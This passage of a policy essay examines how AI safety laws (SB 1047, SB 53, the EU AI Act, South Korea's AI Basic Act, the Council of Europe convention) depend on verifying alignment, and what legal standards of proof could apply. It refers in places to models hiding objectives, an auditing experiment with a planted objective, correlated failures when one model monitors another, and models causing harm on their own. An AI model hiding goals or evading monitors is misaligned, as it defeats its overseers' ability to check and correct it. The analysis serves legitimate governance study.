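Other critics say that interpretability is too immature to serve as legal evidence. The paper accepts this and proposes a voluntary trial instead of a mandate. It gives more weight to the objection that such evidence would only replace one weak assurance with another, since a probe can give the same reading every time without measuring what matters. It therefore proposes requiring three different kinds of internal evidence to agree. If that failed, it says, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

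Another objection comes from researchers who work on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do whatever its goals are. The paper replies that control often doesn't address what the statutes require. Whether that reply works again depends on what they require.

### Strict and soft premises

A provision has a strict premise if permission to train, sell or use a model depends on the model having some property. It has a soft premise if the developer must assess the property or report on it but may go ahead whatever it finds. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a developer who truthfully reports, "We tried to find out whether this model is safe in this respect, and we do not know." The developer could go ahead under a soft premise, because it has filed its report, but not under a strict one.

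SB 1047 and Article 15 of the EU AI Act both set strict requirements. The final text of SB 1047 barred the release of a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm, but the bill never became law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", which people can at least partly measure.

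SB 53, Article 55 of the EU AI Act, South Korea's Act and the Council of Europe convention depend only weakly on verifying that a model is aligned. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their "assessments of catastrophic risks", though it also holds them to any stricter conditions they write into their own safety frameworks. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Korean Act and the convention also contain provisions unrelated to alignment. The convention calls for people to be "notified that they are interacting with such systems", and Article 36 of the Korean Act is headed "Designation of domestic representative". An official can check compliance with either provision without assessing a model's goals.

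None of these provisions makes permission depend on the absence of a hidden objective, so "demand" is too strong a word for what these laws do. The selection is not exhaustive, but it includes the binding laws that Seth and Sankarapu rely on most.

Laws that only loosely assume alignment can be verified still cause problems. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may be true, but readers tend to give it more weight than it deserves, and a law that requires a report on alignment will keep producing such claims. Such a law is also hard to enforce because officials will struggle to prove that a company's statement about a model's hidden objectives was false. They can realistically pursue only false statements about what the company did or knew.

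How much a provision depends on verifying alignment can also vary with how officials interpret it. Many of these provisions call for developers to "mitigate" risks as well as assess them. If an official reads that as a duty to make a sensible effort, the provision depends on verification only weakly, but if the official reads it as a duty to bring the risk below some level, someone has to confirm that the level has been reached.

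### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after its enactment. Its stated purpose includes strengthening national competitiveness and protecting human rights (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). In the English version listed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 32 is headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety", which sounds like a strict requirement.

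The duties under that heading are procedural. According to a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, the operator of a system above a compute threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results. The ministry's draft safety notice adds reporting deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

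The clause still stems at least partly from a worry about alignment. According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, the aim is to prevent major damage if highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable. The Act's implementing decree applies the duty only to systems that meet all three of its conditions. The system must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, it must use cutting-edge technology, and, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, its level of risk must be capable of significantly affecting users' safety and fundamental rights. The third condition still requires a hard judgment, because someone must decide how dangerous a system is before anyone knows whether its operator has to assess the danger.

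So far the clause has had little to apply to. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model yet met the compute standard but that the government expected some to do so soon. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the Act took effect, the government still believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. The government also knew of no domestic service in the Act's other main category, "high-impact" AI, which covers fully automated systems in fields such as energy and transport. Officials will not investigate or penalise anyone for at least the first year.

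After that, the ministry can inspect operators and order them to correct or suspend a service. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,300) and apply only to operators who ignore an order. The suspension power matters more than the fine, because if the ministry suspended a model whose operator could not show that the model would stay under control, it would turn a soft premise into a strict one without any change to the Act.

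*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, proposes dropping the compute criterion and having the country's AI safety institute test deployed models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the findings. Article 32 relies on operators to assess themselves, so this would add an outside check, though it would mostly find failures that had already happened.

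### The Council of Europe convention

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, places duties on states. Article 12 requires each party to "take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI systems (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 16, parties must adopt risk management measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. A state could comply by passing a law that makes companies test their systems and keep records. No clause requires a state to certify that a model is aligned.

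Article 16 comes closest to making verified alignment a strict premise, because it requires parties to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI. But it requires only an assessment, which concerns how people use a system rather than the system's own goals.

Much of the feared danger from frontier models also falls outside the convention. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably not cover a model that misbehaved only inside its developer's offices.

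Each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention chooses how to meet its obligations for private companies. In the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway says it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", and the EU says it will rely on its AI Act. Each party must also report to the others within two years of joining and set up independent oversight. The overseers check whether the state has kept its obligations, not whether claims about a model are true.

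By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification in May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so all three member ratifications are still missing.

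## What counts as legal proof of safety when certainty is impossible?

Any law that permits a model only if it is safe also has to specify how sure someone must be that it is safe. People who draft AI laws have borrowed four of the standards that lawyers and engineers use to decide when evidence is good enough.

| Standard | Origin | Who judges, and when | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Audits of company accounts | An independent auditor, usually once a year | Enough evidence for a stated level of confidence in what the company reports |
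| Reasonable care | The law of negligence | A judge or jury, after harm | The precautions a sensible person would have taken |
| State of the art | Engineering and European product safety law | Regulators before sale, courts after harm | The best methods generally available at the time |
| Certification | Safety rules for machines such as aircraft | A public authority, before use | Evidence that the product meets agreed requirements |

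A developer who truthfully does not know whether its model has a hidden objective would fare quite differently under each of them.

### What an auditor's signature means

Auditors cannot check every invoice in a large company, so they test samples and controls until they have enough evidence for an opinion. They can give two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor states a positive conclusion, such as that the accounts are fairly presented. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questions to staff and comparisons of figures, and the auditor reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. Auditing standards don't define either level as a percentage.

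A limited-assurance conclusion about a model would be easy to write, because "we found no sign of a hidden objective" reports only the result of the search and could be true even if the model were badly misaligned. Reasonable assurance is much harder to give. The official in the earlier example was about 95.5 per cent confident after a clean audit, but already had nearly all of that confidence before the audit began.

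Auditors also need criteria. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, take their definition of assurance from the American standards agency NIST: justifiable confidence, based on evidence, that a property has been achieved. For company accounts, that property fills volumes of accounting rules. Nobody has written the equivalent for a model's goals. An auditor could give reasonable assurance today that a developer ran the tests it promised to run, since there is a written promise and there are logs to compare with it. (California's legislators first put "reasonable assurance" into SB 1047 and later replaced it with "reasonable care".)

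### Reasonable care and the price of a precaution

Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge sank with its cargo. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called over two tugs with pumps, so the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended.

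Hand made the duty depend on the probability of the accident $P$, the size of the loss $L$ and the burden of the precaution $B$. A precaution is due if

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose that a misaligned model could cause a loss of $10 billion and that a precaution costing $50 million would prevent it. The developer owes the precaution if

$$P > \frac{B}{L} = \frac{\$50\ \text{million}}{\$10\ \text{billion}} = 0.5\%$$

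Now suppose that expert estimates of the probability run from 0.01 to 10 per cent. The expected loss then ranges from $1 million, a fiftieth of the precaution's cost, to $1 billion, twenty times the cost. The formula gives no single answer, and averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 5 per cent, at which the formula requires the precaution. The geometric average, which people often use for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, is about 0.3 per cent, at which the formula doesn't require it.

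The disagreement matters less when a precaution is very cheap or very expensive. Whichever expert's estimate is used, the formula requires a precaution that would remove the whole risk if it costs under $1 million, but not if it costs more than $1 billion. The formula can support a duty to run cheap tests even while experts disagree, but it can't settle expensive decisions, such as whether to delay a release by six months. A precaution that works only some of the time also needs a higher probability of loss to justify it. If the $50 million buys an audit with a 58 per cent chance of preventing the loss, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.86 per cent.

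Hand applied the formula without numbers. He pointed to the crowded wartime harbour and the short January days, and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. A court would probably judge an AI company in a similar way, using internal emails, test records and expert testimony about what the company could have foreseen. The injured person normally has to prove carelessness, so a developer that did not know whether its model was aligned could still win if it had taken the precautions worth taking.

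An AI developer sued for negligence could not win just by showing that its competitors were equally lax. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with receivers, but Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) still held the tugs liable, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and courts have the final say on what prudence requires.

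Radios, however, were cheap, fairly reliable and already on the market, so the case gives a claimant little help against a developer who failed to run a test that nobody has invented. It is much more dangerous for a developer who skips a precaution its rivals take. Hand observed that there was no settled custom about radios, but that where some owners had thought them necessary, a court could at least find that those owners were right. If one AI company lets outside teams search its models for hidden objectives before release, the others may one day have to explain to a jury why they did not.

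### Defects that nobody could have found

European product law holds companies to the state of the art, a stricter standard than industry custom. The state of the art is the best knowledge or practice generally available at a given time, even if most companies have not adopted it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take it into account. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) describes this as a moving target, because once a better safeguard becomes established, a provider can no longer call the risk it would have removed acceptable. Providers will mostly show that they have kept up by following harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a product a presumption of legal conformity.

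This works well for a problem with known remedies that keep improving. What it requires is less clear when there is no remedy. Teichmann writes that a high-risk system should stay off the market if even state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level. But Teichmann also allows that, where nobody knows how to deal with a risk, a provider might argue that it has done everything practicable and that the remaining risk is acceptable until someone finds a solution. If the risk is a hidden objective, the first view would keep the model off the market and the second would allow it.

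The state of the art can also protect a manufacturer in liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

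Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover it. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024) traces the defence to lawmakers' response to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects when taken during pregnancy, and questions whether it should still apply to products that contain AI.

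The defence could decide a case about a model with a hidden objective, and a court could rule either way. The developer would argue that no known method finds such objectives reliably. The claimant would answer that three of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment did find one. The directive's wording slightly favours the claimant, since it refers to whether the defect could be discovered, not how reliably. But the researchers had planted that objective and left clues to it in the training data, which helps the developer.

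The defence uses an objective test, so a developer cannot escape liability by failing to look for a defect that someone else's published method would have found. The relevant period also includes the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which the directive defines to include the ability to supply updates. A company that runs its model on its own servers would therefore have to keep up with the research after release.

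The claimant first has to establish a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc argues that AI products make the usual test hard to apply because they exhibit "behavior", and the law holds people, not products, to standards of behaviour. The directive eases the claimant's task by requiring a court to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, but it bears some of the risk of uncertainty that would fall on the claimant in ordinary negligence.

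These rules cover only products that first reach the EU market, or first enter use there, after 8 December 2026, so as of 5 December 2026 no product falls under them. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. Models already on sale stay under the directive's 1985 predecessor, which contains a similar defence. The answer may also vary by country, because a member state can withhold the defence. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, a new national law that does so must be specific, justified and proportionate, and the state must notify the European Commission.

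### How aircraft software gets certified

Developers who don't know whether their product is safe have the least leeway under certification, because they must satisfy an authority before anyone uses the product. Yet aviation authorities routinely certify software that nobody can test thoroughly enough to show that it meets the failure rate they want.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where that rate comes from. American and European rules require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of an aircraft type. Suppose a type has 100 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about ten million hours. If each plane has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each condition may arise no more than about once in a billion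 flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

By the $3/n$ rule, showing by testing that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

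Engineers had hoped to get round this in two ways. One was to track how a program improves as programmers remove bugs and then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from a real experiment and calculated that, for one program, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The other was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and a computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails with probability $p$ on a given input, and the failures are independent, the vote fails with probability

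$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ that is about three in a trillion, which would be ample. But when researchers had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testing cannot settle the matter for better software either. If joint failures came once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal none. (Anyone who plans to have one language model watch over another should worry about the same thing, particularly if both learned from similar data.)

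Butler and Finelli called this a "terrible bind". Society must either accept a much higher failure rate or give up on demonstrating the rate by experiment. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

Aviation kept the target for the aircraft but stopped trying to measure whether the software meets it. The industry guidelines in force when Rushby wrote, DO-178B, list 66 objectives for developing and checking software, such as reviews, tests and records that link every requirement to the code. Software whose failure could destroy the plane has to meet all 66, while software at the second-lowest level has to meet 28. People independent of the development team must carry out some of the checks. The later edition, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,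 gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, because none produced "results in which confidence can be placed".

It isn't obvious why meeting more objectives should make failure rarer. In an earlier talk, Rushby's *Scientific Certification*, he caricatured the reasoning as "we'll show how hard we've tried". By 2011 he had a better answer, drawn from Littlewood and others. Some software contains no dangerous fault at all and will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Extra checking raises the probability that a given program is one of these, and

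$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

If experts put the chance of a dangerous fault at one in a thousand, and testing shows that a faulty version would fail at most once in 100,000 uses, then the chance of the fault causing a failure in any one use is at most one in a hundred million. Testing alone could not have established so low a figure. But the first number is a judgment, so the result is no more reliable than the experts who supplied it.

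The record suggests that the approach works. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no one had attributed a passenger crash to software error. He gave much of the credit to conditions that rules cannot create, including thorough accident investigations, a small number of experienced firms and designs that change slowly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software largely did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. Process checks are weakest at catching such errors because they compare a program with its written requirements.

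Frontier models would be harder to certify than flight software. Engineers can trace a line of flight software back to the requirement that explains it, but no one can do this for a model's weights. Developers also release new models every few months, while aviation took 20 years to replace its software standard DO-178B. An authority could still certify that a developer followed a demanding process. But aviation trusts its process mainly because decades of experience show that planes built that way rarely crash, and frontier models have no comparable record.

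### Safety cases and the problem of advocacy

Where no trusted checklist exists, a regulator can ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues sketch one for the AI Act's duty to protect systems against attack. They start from the legal duty, choose a strategy, such as blocking combinations of characters known to make a model leak hidden instructions, and attach evidence that the block works. Their notation can also be used to record counterclaims.

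A developer chooses the claims, evidence and argument in its safety case, and it wants to sell the product, so the case may be one-sided. One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Rushby reports that an independent review found the safety case worthless. According to the review, the people who prepared it had largely assumed that the plane was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

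Defenders reply that every approval rests on an argument, and that a safety case at least puts that argument in writing. Rushby makes this point about checklists. The committee that writes a standard has reasons for thinking its list of tests is enough, but it seldom records them. If the tests do not suit a particular product, officials may approve it without anyone noticing. When the argument is written down, officials can challenge its weakest step. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic's risk report that the risk was probably low but rejected much of the report's reasoning.

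The reply works only if a competent critic sees the evidence and can refuse approval. If nobody outside the company can reject a safety case, it is advocacy. METR did not fully meet either condition, because it had only Anthropic's report as evidence and no power over the release.

### Alignment plausibility

In July 2026 three researchers from the health organisation PATH and University College London proposed a standard of this kind for AI in healthcare. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) focuses mainly on chatbots that people use for mental health support. The researchers believe that these chatbots can do harm slowly, for instance by fostering dependency or reinforcing distorted beliefs over months of conversation, and that filters which look for dangerous messages will miss this. Australia's medicines regulator has told developers of general-purpose models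 either to prevent people from using them for health support or to show that they are safe for it.

The proposal is modelled on biological plausibility, the part of an application for a new medical product that explains why the product should work. For example, the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor explains how its light sensor tracks blood flow. The developer of an AI product would have to show that it had specified suitable values, drawing on clinicians' ethical codes, that it had trained the model towards them, and that it was monitoring the product in use for drift and gradual harm. Evidence from before and after release would support each claim.

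Safety cases for AI usually argue that a model is incapable of causing harm, that outside controls prevent it from doing so, or that people can trust the model even though it could cause harm. Williams and colleagues rule out the first argument for a therapy chatbot, because any model that can discuss suicide can discuss it badly, and they think controls are not enough either. They therefore rely on trust, which they acknowledge is the argument the field is least equipped to make. They also acknowledge that the science of measuring alignment is far less developed than physiology, but they treat this as a reason to adopt the standard now, so that developers have to build the missing tools.

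"Plausible" accurately describes what developers can currently show, and is a much better word than "verified". The proposal would also raise the standard, since many chatbots now give mental health support without any such demonstration. But medical regulators do not approve treatments just because they are plausible. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, but a large trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

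The alignment plausibility proposal is less careful than its name suggests. Williams and colleagues want supporting evidence, but they leave the choice of metrics largely to the developer, with regulators setting minimum expectations if they wish. They also describe their three claims as together sufficient to justify trust, which is too strong given that they call the field's measuring tools immature. Alignment plausibility would be a real gain if a regulator required it in addition to trials that follow patients for months. Accepting it in place of such trials would lower the standard, although the name would describe the lower standard accurately.

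Researchers can measure a therapy chatbot's outcomes, such as whether its users become more isolated. But a frontier model that might be hiding an objective may have no comparable outcome to measure until it acts on that objective, so the case for its safety would have to rest almost entirely on a plausible story.

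## Why did California drop its demand for assurance of safety?

California's legislators considered several standards of proof in 2024. In February Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from AI models larger than any that existed at the time. The first version would have required a developer to consider whether it could rule out the possibility that a planned model would be dangerous. By June the bill required reasonable assurance instead, and by the end of August it mostly required reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices.

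Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, sponsoring a bill means promoting it and usually helping to write it.

### The positive safety determination

As first printed, the bill would have required developers to decide, before training a very large model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". The amended text of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), preserves the original definition. A developer could make the determination if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that others might later make to the model.

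A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered a model that could do $500 million of damage by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and threats of similar severity. The harm had to be much more difficult to cause without such a model. The clause was therefore mostly about capabilities. A model's own goals mattered mainly under the provision about acting on its own, and under a separate rule against starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or "the covered model itself", could use its abilities to cause such harm.

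To make the determination, a developer would have had to know the limits of a model that did not exist yet, including abilities that outside experts might add to it. The bill also let a developer qualify by comparing the planned model with an existing one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general. This would have helped a company following behind the leaders, but not one training the most capable model yet, which was the case legislators worried about most.

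The developer then had to certify the basis for its decision, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made an error in good faith still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the bill's other duties.

### An exemption nobody had to claim

In April Wiener changed "shall" to "may", so that developers no longer had to consider making the determination, and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate, because the determination exempted a developer from most of the bill's requirements. Without it, a developer could still train the model, but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and certify compliance every year.

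The test stayed the same in April, but by early June it had become "reasonable assurance that a covered model does not have a hazardous capability". Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1.

The exemption was dropped in the first Assembly committee to hear the bill, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by committee staff members Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney for a hearing on 18 June, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the bill put developers in "a perpetual catch-22", because they had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they knew the test results. Sharp and Tosney agreed that this was an impossible position. They also thought the exemption made little sense in a bill that assumed all models above a certain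 size were risky.

The Chamber went further and wrote that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models. That was wrong, at least after April, because the catch-22 made the exemption hard to get, but a developer could train a model without it.

After removing the exemption, the committee made the rest of the bill stricter. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Sharp and Tosney concluded from a dictionary definition that the word might only require developers to try, so the amendments changed it to "shall not". The amendments also required every developer of a covered model to have a safety protocol that provided reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it listed.

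### Did the early text ask for the impossible?

Supporters could say that nobody had to prove anything, because the exemption was optional and the ordinary duties allowed a model to have dangerous capabilities if its safeguards were good enough. The text also ruled out certainty as the standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

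Critics could answer that each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, still had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company met the bill's requirements, including a protocol that provided reasonable assurance. Perjury normally involves a knowing lie, which should protect honest mistakes. But California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. On this view, no officer could honestly vouch for a model whose limits nobody understood.

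The bill left room for doubt, because the certificate had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol might not be enough. An officer could have described the company's doubts and still signed truthfully. But large enough doubts would have been incompatible with "reasonable assurance", and the bill didn't specify how large.

The duty to allow for later changes to a model was harder to defend. As the bill stood in June, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount needed for a model to be covered. Sharp and Tosney noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). Leaked figures, which they treated with some caution, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion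 tokens. On those figures, someone could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much text as it was first trained on. Sharp and Tosney wrote of the developer's duty to guarantee safety after any retraining below the threshold, "It is not clear that this is possible."

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, made the more basic objection that safety depends on how people apply a model, as it does with an electric motor, and that legislators should regulate the applications. If he is right, a developer can't assure safety by examining only the model, however good the tests become. His argument works better for misuse than for damage a model causes on its own, because that danger lies partly in the model.

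The critics seem right about the exemption, which the leading developers could hardly have claimed honestly before training. Their case against the bill as a whole was weaker, because in 2024 a developer could probably have given reasonable assurance about most models on the grounds that they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Sharp and Tosney thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause one. That argument has since become harder to make. By June 2026 METR could no longer put an upper bound on what Claude Mythos 5 could do. This kind of standard gets harder to meet as models become more capable, which is also when it matters more.

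### From assurance to care

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering to support the bill if he amended it. The company objected to penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, because basic research into which precautions work was still under way. It wanted the state to judge a developer's safety plan mainly after a catastrophe, and it wanted the Frontier Model Division removed from the bill.

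Wiener adopted many of these suggestions on 15 August. The lawyer Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, because "models can behave in unexpected ways" and "not all potential harms could be foreseen". Calvin presented this as a clarification that used the most common standard in liability law. It reads more like a concession. If developers cannot foresee every harm, they can still take sensible precautions, but it is much harder for them to assure anyone that no serious harm will follow. (Most of the other amendments that day also answered complaints from companies or open-source developers, so the stated reason was probably not the only one.)

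| Text of 2024 | Operative words | What a developer had to know |
|---|---|---|
| February and April | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | What a model could not do, before training it and even after experts had modified it |
| Early June | "reasonable assurance that a covered model does not have a hazardous capability" | The same, with high but not complete confidence |
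| Committee version, June | "reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce" a model posing an unreasonable risk | That its tests and safeguards would keep the risk of catastrophe within reason |
| August | "reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model | Which precautions a sensible developer would take |

The first two rows apply only to developers who wanted the exemption. The amendments also let developers record their tests before release instead of specifying them before training, which removed the rest of the catch-22.

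A developer who truthfully did not know whether its model was safe could have met the August standard, but the California Legislature's final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still barred the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". This ban applied however careful the developer had been. The June version said "can cause or enable". The change from "can" to "will" matters because a very capable model can contribute to many kinds of harm, but whether it will do so depends on its safeguards and on the people using it. The developer no longer had to give assurance that the risk was low, so in a dispute the Attorney General would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable.

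Wiener weakened the enforcement provisions at the same time. In June, the committee had expanded the Frontier Model Division's powers to include accrediting auditors and adjusting the compute threshold, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The August changes eliminated the division, moved its main duties to the existing Government Operations Agency, and enlarged the board to nine members. They also replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury with a "statement of compliance" that a senior officer would send to the Attorney General, though lying in it would still have been unlawful under existing rules on false documents.

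The Attorney General could now seek civil penalties from a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A company that took poor precautions but caused no such harm or threat would have paid no penalty, although a court could still have ordered it to stop.

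The bill kept outside audits but changed their purpose. The April version offered auditors optional accreditation. The June version would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. Because compliance then included reasonable assurance, the auditor would have needed some view on whether the model was safe. The August version would have required annual audits from 2026, with the auditor reporting on the developer's "steps to comply", which an auditor can check from documents and interviews. The developer would have had to publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

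### A veto on other grounds

Scientists disagreed about the bill until the end. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, joined the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in signing a letter that supported the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University opposed it because no developer could predict every use of a model, and she feared that the threat of liability would stop companies from sharing models openly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the feared catastrophes were far-fetched. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill's underlying concerns were "hypothetical", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

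Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting. He did not claim that the standard was impossible to meet. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about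 how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The bill's author dropped the word "assurance" because harms are hard to foresee, and the governor then rejected the remaining duties, mainly because he thought they applied to the wrong things.

### Disclosure instead of assurance

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to advise on what to do next. Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. The report cited historical examples, including tobacco companies that knew their products were harmful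 long before the public did. It concluded that policy should bring out what companies know, which is a different aim from making them vouch for an outcome.

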